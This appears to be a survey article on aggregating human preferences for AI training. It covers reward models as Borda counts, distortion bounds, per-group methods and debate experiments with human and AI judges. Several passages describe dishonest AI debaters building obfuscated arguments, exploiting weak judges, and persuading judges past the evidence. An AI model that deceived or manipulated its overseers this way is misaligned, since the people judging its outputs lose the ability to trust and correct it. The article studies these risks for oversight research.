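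Many of these habits concerned how people write. Surface features such as explanation length and the use of quotations were enough to identify the author 50% of the time. The labels differed too, with one person choosing "neutral" more often than the others and another choosing "contradiction" most often. But with four people and two language tasks, the study can't show how stable people's values are. It also tested only whether habits carried over to new items, not whether they lasted for months.

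Ivey and colleagues trained language models on labels that NUTMEG had cleaned, then tested how well the models predicted the answers of people who had contributed nothing to the training data. Modelling demographic groups separately improved the predictions for judgements of politeness, so at least some of the differences between groups extended to new members. It made no significant difference for offensiveness. When the researchers read the offensiveness data, they found that people disagreed about matters such as whether a swear word makes an encouraging remark offensive.

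## What the learned model does with disagreement

When people's considered answers conflict, the AI system still has to act. An ordinary reward model settles the conflict without anyone choosing a rule. It gives each reply a single score, and fitting those scores to everyone's pooled answers amounts to an election among the replies.

### A reward model as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda score reflects how often people prefer it to the other replies, averaged over all of them. For example, imagine that 60% of people rank reply A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each row below shows the share of people who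 prefer that reply to each rival, and the last column adds up the shares:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously, but the model ranks B first. If C's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B. Those scores predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, although only 40% do. No set of three scores can match all three results, and the unanimous win over C raises B's score.

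The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair asked equally often, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if some replies come up more often than others, wins against those replies count for more. In the example, if the developer draws both replies in each comparison from the same pool, and C makes up less than a fifth of that pool, the model puts A first. Whether the model ranks A above B therefore depends on how often people see C, which is nobody's favourite.

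Language models often give the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and every near-copy of C helps B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because they compute all the scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a model reverse even a unanimous preference, for example by scoring C above B when everyone prefers B.

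Many developers replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This changes the voting rule to one that ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, although it looks like data cleaning. Reply A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

### Whether A or B should win

The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many consider a voting rule defective if it can fail to choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures that reward models inherit from Borda. If the system gave everyone B, the 60% of people who prefer A to B could fairly object that they were the majority.

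The argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable. Critics object that this favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The choice is easier if we know how strongly people feel. Here are two populations with exactly the rankings above, where each number is the value of a reply to a person, from 0 to 1:

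| | Value to the 60% (A, B, C) | Value to the 40% (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Population 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

B has a much higher average value than A in population 1 and a much lower one in population 2. But if people always choose the reply they value more, both populations give identical answers, so the reward model ranks B first in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons. A reward model does recover it when people's differences from the average are independent across replies and have the same distribution for every reply. That condition fails when a reply matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

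Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information lowers the response's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the rest, the average gain is 3.2 points, but the reward model learns to prefer responses that leave it out. They also warn that a system that always served the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

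Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. The 60% who want A to win can claim to prefer C to B, and if just over a third of them do, B's score falls below A's 1.2 and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preference. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, but 40% of the time the system would adopt a reply that the majority voted against.

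### How far pooled comparisons can fall short

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often people slip gives some indication of how strongly they feel. Suppose the rationality parameter β is 4.6, so that a person picks a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time. In population 1, the majority barely prefers A to B and often slips, so 63% of all choices favour B. In population 2, only 30% do. In both populations, most choices favour the reply that is better on average.

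Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a measure called distortion to describe how badly a training method can do. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any system could achieve to the average value the trained system achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what was possible.

When each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit for every number of replies:

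(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 4.6 the limit is about 2.34. The proof uses a population in which a minority strongly prefers one special reply and everyone else slightly prefers the others. For instance, 19% of people might value the special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The majority's preference is so weak that they still pick the special reply 39% of the time, and every comparison in the dataset splits 50 to 50. The special reply is worth 0.19 on average and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal which reply is special.

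The standard method has a weaker guarantee. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion could be as high as 5.5 at β = 4.6. With the penalty, which developers normally use, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which one popular reply appears in most comparisons, but the penalty stops the system from writing it. The other replies' scores depend mainly on how often people preferred them to the popular one. A reply that a tiny minority loves can therefore outscore one that most people moderately like, and the system learns to write the higher-scoring reply almost every time.

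This construction relies on comparisons between outputs that are very different from the system's own. Developers often have people compare replies from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the compared replies match the system's output. They also assume that everyone has the same β, but β varied sixfold among people in the bar experiment.

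An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the 2.34 limit, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, instead of using a single score. If one reply beats all the others, as A does in the original example, Nash learning always gives that reply. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it picks among the three at random. But everyone still gets the same mix, so a minority can get nothing it wants even when the average result is good.

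### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a range of possible scores for each reply. In one version, it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices by

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A large σ suggests that something missing from the data, such as who was answering, affects how people judge the reply.

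They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some respondents had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The last two rows use a version that learns a probability for each of several possible scores:

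| Reward model | Favoured the harmful reply | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores, which penalises replies that do well by one standard and badly by the other. Learning the spread of scores did not help by itself.

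The method is easy to adopt because it works on ordinary anonymous comparisons, but those comparisons may contain little information about the spread. If people split evenly between two replies, the formula fits equally well with any σ. Careless answers can also look like a spread of opinion. Ranking by the low end is a choice about values, because a few strong objections can give a low rank to a reply that most people want. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned spread matches the real spread of people's opinions.

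### Learning a model for each group

A developer who can tell the 60% from the 40% can give each group whichever of A and B it prefers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. The lower limit on the misfit is larger for a group with more distinctive preferences and a smaller share of the data. In the paper's film-review example, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The system trained on the pooled preferences wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

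If nobody has recorded people's groups, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them from the answers. Their algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. This requires several answers from each person. Gölz and colleagues point out that people can't be sorted into groups from one anonymous comparison each. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical work in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, under restrictive assumptions about the form people's values can take.

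Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, take groups as given, for example from a user's settings or saved instructions. Their method needs only one comparison per person and simultaneously extends the best possible guarantee on average value to every named group. Without it, the developer would have to train a separate system for every combination of groups, because people can belong to several at once. They tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning produced, but only 1.08 times as good as what the new method produced.

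The guarantee is weaker for small groups because it depends on how many of a group's members have answered. It is also no better than the general limit when group membership is unrelated to preferences, which is sometimes nearly true of demographic groups.

Giving different groups of users different answers works for questions that mainly affect the person asking, such as how long a film review should be. It doesn't settle how an AI should respond to someone who wants help writing a cruel message about a colleague, because the message affects the colleague whichever group the user belongs to.

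### Protecting the worst-off group

When everyone must share one system, Chakraborty and colleagues train it to maximise the score of whichever group is doing worst. This egalitarian aim can conflict with a high average. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian would pick the first.

To find the worst-off group, a developer has to compare scores between groups, and Bradley–Terry scores don't support that comparison. Suppose one group's reward model gives A 3 and B 1, while another's gives A 0 and B 2. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, since they depend only on the gap between scores. The lowest score is then 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Developers could measure each group's scores from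 a shared baseline, such as the untrained system's replies. Even then, a group that answers more carelessly will have smaller gaps and may look worse or better off than it is.

The rule also ignores group size. The group with the lowest score has as much power if it contains 1% of people as if it contains 99%, even if its members all believe the same false claim. *MPO* (2025) also mentions practical problems, such as unstable training and the expense of fitting several reward models.

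### Choosing whose answers count

Every method described so far takes the respondents as given, but much of the result depends on who is recruited. In an ordinary pooled dataset, someone who answers 1,000 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who answers 100. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend treating the data like a survey, in which researchers define the population they want to represent, recruit to match it and reweight the answers where recruitment falls short. This requires information about respondents that developers rarely publish. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis which found that reports on major models almost stopped describing respondents after 2022.

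A representative sample doesn't solve the Pell Grant problem. If low-income students are 20% of users but only 10% of respondents, the developer can double the weight of their answers, and other users will still outvote them four to one. The developer might do better to ask only the students who could qualify for the grant, since they gain or lose most from the answer. For a question about a drug dose, the developer would ask pharmacists.

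These cases are easy because most people would agree on who should answer. It is harder to say who should decide whether an AI should help someone write a joke about a religion. The candidates include the person asking, the religion's members and the public, and each may give a different answer. Collecting more comparisons can show how much the result depends on which group is chosen, but it can't determine which group to choose. A developer can at least keep each person's answers separate, as Xu, Santosh and Plank urge, so that others can recalculate the result with a different group.

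### Acting on common ground, or waiting

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that an aligned AI system doesn't need an answer to every question. They propose that when the system recognises a disagreement between people, it should look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. If there isn't one, it should leave the matter to further human deliberation.

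The Pell Grant case shows the proposal at its best. One sentence with a link would help the students who need the grant and barely inconvenience the others. Averaging two fixed replies or voting between them could not produce this option, so a system that can write new replies has an advantage over a voting rule.

Waiting is harder to defend as a general fallback. Irving and Askell themselves give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right. The kidney experiments raise a similar problem, because a donated kidney remains usable for only a day or two. People who disagree about which patient should get it would all reject letting it go to waste. When everyone considers delay a bad choice, the system needs a rule that people agreed on beforehand.

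In other cases, delay gives one side what it wants. Emergency contraception works only within a few days, so an AI that declines to explain how to get it until people settle their moral disagreement has in practice sided with those who oppose its use. If a landlord and a tenant disagree about an eviction, postponing the decision lets the tenant stay while the landlord goes unpaid. Always waiting when people disagree lets those who prefer the status quo block change, and gives them a reason to prolong the disagreement.

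Irving and Askell defend inaction as "hopefully safe" because it matches a world without powerful AI. This argument is most convincing for drastic, irreversible actions, where a mistake could be catastrophic and an unnecessary delay wastes some time. It is weaker once people depend on a system. For example, a hospital that has replaced its scheduling staff with an AI would still be without those staff if it switched the AI off.

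Developers can test whether waiting is neutral by offering it to respondents as an option. In the example with three replies, the system can act on B, the apparent compromise, if the 60% would rather accept it than wait. If they would rather wait, and the 40% would rather wait than accept A, no reply is acceptable to everyone. Developers might also learn from the answers that delay mostly harms one group, and they would then have to decide how much that group's objection should count.

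Courts routinely have to rule even when the judges disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest that AI systems could follow the courts' practice of issuing one binding decision and recording the dissents. That could mean taking the action that is easiest to reverse, telling the people affected that others disagreed and why, and giving them a way to have a person review the decision.

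## Whether arguments, groups and assistance improve judgement

When an AI system hands a difficult decision back to people, the result depends on how well they can judge it. To improve that judgement, researchers have mostly tried letting people hear arguments before they answer. In a method called debate, two advocates defend opposite answers, and a judge reads their arguments and picks a winner. The advocates are usually two copies of the same AI system, which developers would train to win.

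In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell give the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One advocate proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first advocate has no answer, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand but must be able to follow each reply.

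The hope is that a debater who lies will lose, because the opponent knows as much as the liar and gains by exposing the lie. Training a system to win debates would then also train it to be truthful.

In consultancy, only one advocate argues, for a single answer that may be wrong. Researchers usually assign the advocate the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the advocate will be right half the time. They use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the AI system's output.

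Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument, and will drop a bias once someone points it out, could reach better answers than they would alone. A judge who likes arguments that confirm their prejudices would reward them, and training would produce more of them. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition. The range between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might differ from question to question.

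A direct test would measure people's skill as judges, then let advocates practise against skilled and unskilled judges separately. Advocates need practice because an inexperienced liar may lose to an honest opponent whom a more experienced liar would beat. None of the experiments with human judges described below used this design.

### Early experiments with human judges

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They looked for ways debaters could cheat, and changed the rules whenever they found one. One trick was to make ambiguous claims. For example, a debater might call a drug safe, and decide only after hearing the objection whether that meant at a low dose or at any dose.

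Their remedy was cross-examination. A copy of the debater is saved at each statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since then, so a debater who changes the meaning risks contradicting the copy. AISI notes that experiments with people can only approximate this, because nobody can copy a human mind.

Barnes and Christiano could not fix a problem they call the obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither debater can find. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is not prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A judge could probably see through this example. In the physics debates, however, dishonest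 arguments looked much like honest ones, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying.

Honest arguments are also hard to check when they are long. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had about 30 steps each before they were half finished. If mistakes in different steps are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps can be only 74% sure that all of them are right.

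Later experiments measured accuracy on reading comprehension. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed judges arguments for two answers to a multiple-choice question, one correct and one incorrect. The judges were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. An earlier version with a single round of arguments hadn't helped either.

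Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled debaters. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a first-hand account of the experiment, they hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judges had not read. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in that experiment reached up to 88% accuracy on reading questions they would otherwise have struggled with.

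In both of these successful experiments, the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, so debate could have helped simply by revealing what the text said. Debate may help less when judges already have an opinion, or when nobody has a text that settles the question.

### Judges who believed or doubted the science on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued from scientific sources for three rounds, either in a debate against a copy of itself or as a lone consultant. Judges could ask it questions, and they gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. There were 448 debates and 448 consultant sessions.

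Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The paper's summary reports a larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, which is the difference between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). About half of that difference arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

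The experiment is weaker evidence about correcting false beliefs than it seems, because the sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others (62.0% against 64.2% in the debates). Their general doubt about the scientific consensus evidently had little effect on their answers about these particular claims.

Judges were overconfident in both conditions, but less so after debate. Their Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% appears to score 0.25 on the version used here, so the debate judges' stated confidence was only slightly more informative than always answering 50%, and the consultancy judges' was less informative.

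### Unfamiliar science in 2026

The most recent experiment is larger overall, but its participants were split among five conditions and each judged only one session. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

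| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 11 | 18 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of tests. But the people in that row started below the 50% expected from guessing. By design, about half of them held a mistaken general belief about their topic, and only 9 of those 45 picked the true statement at first. After the debate 20 of the 45 did, so most of this group still chose the false statement.

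After the debate, 53 of the 92 were right, which is not clearly better than guessing. Some of the gain may be chance, since people who guess unluckily the first time tend to do better the second. Chance can't explain all of it, because people who are guessing would also switch from right to wrong, and only four did.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100. The two methods' final scores differ by 9 points, but chance alone would produce a gap that size about a quarter of the time, so the comparison is less decisive than the table suggests.

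Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people in the first two rows ended up about equally accurate. But with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions had no outside check. At least one question looks doubtful. The researchers sorted people partly by whether they agreed that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and counted anyone who denied it as mistaken. But someone thinking of a whole organ ready for transplant could reasonably deny it.

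### Do stronger judges gain more?

These results don't settle whether debate has a threshold. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with mistaken general beliefs gained more than people with correct ones (24 points compared with 9), but they had more room to improve. Believing something false about an unfamiliar technology also doesn't make someone bad at weighing arguments.

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges, whose ability varies more widely. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy after reading the debates, as the threshold idea predicts for a weak judge. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 started almost level with GPT-5.2, at 85.3%, but fell to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

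Another possibility is that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate could harm AI judges that were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model. Human judges don't fit this explanation well, because debate helped them even though they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues call the interpretation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the capability gap between debaters and judges.

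Some of their AI judges did show a kind of amplification. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a correct or mistaken general belief, debate tended to push it further towards that belief. Its accuracy on the debated question rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with correct beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with mistaken ones. These shifts were small, and a model instructed to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it. Human judges with mistaken beliefs became more accurate after debate.

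### Voting, confidence and discussion

Groups did better than individuals in Carro and colleagues' data when the researchers counted votes. They put the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before reading the debate and in 45 (62.5%) after.

They also tried weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence. If two people choose A with a confidence of 40 each and one chooses B with 90, B wins by 90 to 80. Weighted votes were right in 33 groups before the debate (45.8%) and 47 after it (65.3%), the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. But weighting added only two correct groups at each stage, so accuracy rose by the same 19 points after the debate with or without it.

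Individuals in these groups gained 13 points, and ordinary voting can turn a gain of that size into the larger gain. If three people judge independently and each person's chance of being right rises from 48% to 61%, the chance that their majority is right rises from 47% to 66%. This is a small-scale case of Condorcet's theorem, and it depends on the debate having raised people's chances of being right above 50%.

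Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to keep. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read debates gave the right answer 61.3% of the time. Among the 27.6% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right. A developer could use this filter if answers were cheap to collect, though it would discard more than 70% of them.

AISI distinguishes two ways of using confidence to weight people's choices. A developer can give less weight to a person's less confident choices, which requires only confidence ratings, or give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, which also requires questions with known answers. Either method can go wrong if something raises confidence without raising accuracy, as consultancy did.

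Discussion also raised confidence without improving accuracy. In one of Carro and colleagues' conditions, people who had read a debate talked it over for 3 to 10 minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six switched from wrong to right. If a developer weighted votes by confidence after such a discussion, the weights would mostly reflect how reassuring people found the discussion.

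Groups can also talk people out of correct answers. Carro and colleagues found signs of this in panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which they had instructed to hold mistaken beliefs. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion.

| Panel of AI judges | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
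| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, while in the varied panels mistaken minorities gave way more often. This reversal is clear for panels of seven but could be due to chance for panels of three. The varied panels mixed several models and gave them different personal backgrounds, so either change could explain the difference. The results may not apply to people, because the copies shared all their training and got their beliefs from an instruction. They are better evidence of a risk in panels of identical AI graders, where one model's mistake can become the majority view.

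### More time

Giving respondents longer to think means collecting fewer answers. AISI lists this trade-off as an open question and cites work suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices. Extra time rarely changes the answer to an easy question, and it may be wasted on a question that is too hard for the person.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the kind of error. Suppose a developer can buy either three quick answers from different people or one slow answer. If the quick errors are independent and each person is usually right, the majority of the three is more accurate than a single quick answer, and the slow answer is worth buying only if it is more accurate still. But if a shared misconception leaves most people wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single quick answer, and the slow answer is the better purchase even if reflection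 helps only modestly.

The debate experiments don't show how much of their gain comes from the extra time alone. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included a group that spent the same amount of time reconsidering without any arguments. Reconsidering probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because people under consultancy also had a chance to reconsider and did not improve, though the one-sided argument may have cancelled any benefit.

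### Help from an AI assistant

An assistant that gives its own verdict is much like a consultant. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions therefore show what people do with AI advice that may be wrong:

| Judge's first answer | Answer the AI defended | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
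| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

About three-quarters of the judges who were initially wrong corrected their answers when the AI defended the right one, but half of those who were initially right gave up their answers when it defended the wrong one. The AI was about as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one, so the judges could learn nothing useful from which side it took and should have changed their minds only when its evidence was good enough. They over-relied on the AI, meaning that they followed its advice more than its accuracy justified.

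The same behaviour could mean relying too little on a more accurate assistant. Across all sessions, judges were right 84% of the time when the AI defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If people responded the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, so they would do better to accept all its answers. AISI therefore asks whether people follow an assistant too much or too little given its accuracy. But if people always follow the assistant, the developer is training on the assistant's judgement instead of theirs.

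AISI points to Bridgers and colleagues (2024) for methods of assisting raters and of combining human with AI ratings. A developer who combines the ratings afterwards can collect the person's answer before any advice influences it. Advice given beforehand can supply facts the person lacks, but their answer then depends partly on the AI, so agreement between the two is no longer independent confirmation.

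A second assistant arguing the opposite side may protect people from bad advice. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each human judge read a debate and then chatted with two AI systems that argued for opposite statements. After the chat, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose by 5 points.

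### When the AI persuades better than people do

All of this becomes riskier as AI systems get better at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and was almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. If AI is also more persuasive when arguing before a judge, early experiments with student debaters probably understate how well it could defend a false answer.

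But persuasion experiments measure how much people change their views or behaviour, and a donation is not a correct or incorrect answer. Greater persuasive skill could make judges more accurate if it helps honest advocates more than dishonest ones. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the AI persuaded 75% of mistaken judges when it argued for the right answer and 51% of correct judges when it argued for the wrong one, so the truth did have an advantage. If greater skill raised both figures to 95%, the judge's answer would depend almost entirely on which side the AI took.

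Debate at least sets one skilled persuader against another. Carro and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues got better results from debate when they optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. That is encouraging, although those debaters could quote from the text they were arguing about.

Training debaters against a particular judge is a harder test, because they can learn its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters could learn to exploit human judges in the same way. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the AI mostly argued from conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories, according to two AI models that classified the arguments. A system rewarded for winning could learn to use any tactic that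 worked, including these.

### From facts to values

The accuracy figures above all come from questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues chose such questions because a debate about a subjective question might change people's views without improving them, and nobody could tell from the answers whether the views had improved. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, discussion brought people's moral ratings closer together, but this does not necessarily mean the ratings improved.

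Debate may also do less to resolve disagreements about values, because it has helped most when the debaters could bring out facts that the judge lacked. Suppose the question is whether an AI should tell a frightened patient their chances of survival before they ask. A debater can cite how many patients later say they wanted to know, and a judge who had guessed wrong about that may change their answer. But if judges still weigh honesty and comfort differently once they know the facts, the winner depends on who is judging.

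Weighting answers by confidence is also harder to defend here. On factual questions, confident people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right more often, which is a reason to give them more say. On the question about the patient, someone may be certain because they have never considered the other side. If two people see merit in both answers and choose comfort with a confidence of 45 each, one person who chooses honesty with a confidence of 100 would outweigh them.

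Debate might also change the values it is meant to reveal. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that human values depend on context and can change over time, and ask how interacting with AI systems will alter them. A judge who enters a debate valuing comfort and leaves valuing honesty may have corrected a mistake by their own standards, or may have been swayed by a very persuasive AI. Correction is the more likely explanation if the judge still holds the new view after hearing an equally skilled argument for the other side and some weeks later.

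Debate may still help with value questions because many of them contain something people can check. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. If an advocate had to defend rejecting someone because of their name, the argument might sound racist enough to change the judge's mind. Researchers could measure whether debate reduces this bias, which the judges themselves would reject. They couldn't use the same method to decide how much comfort to give up for honesty, because no answer to that question has comparable agreement.

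## Experiments to run before relying on a learned value model

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list seven questions about human judges that they believe only experiments can answer. Most of the questions apply equally to respondents who simply compare two replies. Researchers have made uneven progress on them since 2019:

| Question | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| How well do people judge by default? | Several experiments on questions of fact, with mixed results |
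| Can we tell good judges from bad ones? | Retests and known-answer questions help, but methods that rely on agreement can mistake dissent for error |
| Does skill carry over between subjects? | Carro and colleagues tried a second question on the same topic, but not a new subject |
| Can training make people better judges? | A short course still improved forecasts one to two years later, but there is little evidence about judging AI replies |
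| Which questions do people answer better? | Agreement varies widely between tasks, and wording matters |
| Would limits on the arguments help? | Cross-examination countered one trick in 2020, but later experiments did not compare calm arguments with emotional ones |
| Do people judge better together? | Voting raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, while discussion raised only confidence |

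Even the first question is less settled than it might seem from the number of experiments. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show that people could successfully supervise AI with simple methods. Part of that success probably came from evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

AISI drew on the seven questions for its list of eight problems about human error in training. The debate experiments have begun to explore several of these, which concern confidence, voting, discussion, time and AI assistants. Others have received less attention. People who don't know a subject can often judge from an expert's tone and crispness whether to trust them, and AISI asks whether AI replies carry similar signals. It also asks which questions a person should put to a strong AI system to find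 out whether its answer is right. AISI knows of no earlier work on whether small changes in the input can produce large changes in the outcome when people take part in methods such as debate. In 2026, Voudouris and colleagues still considered it an open question in the field what human feedback measures.

### Finding questions with right answers

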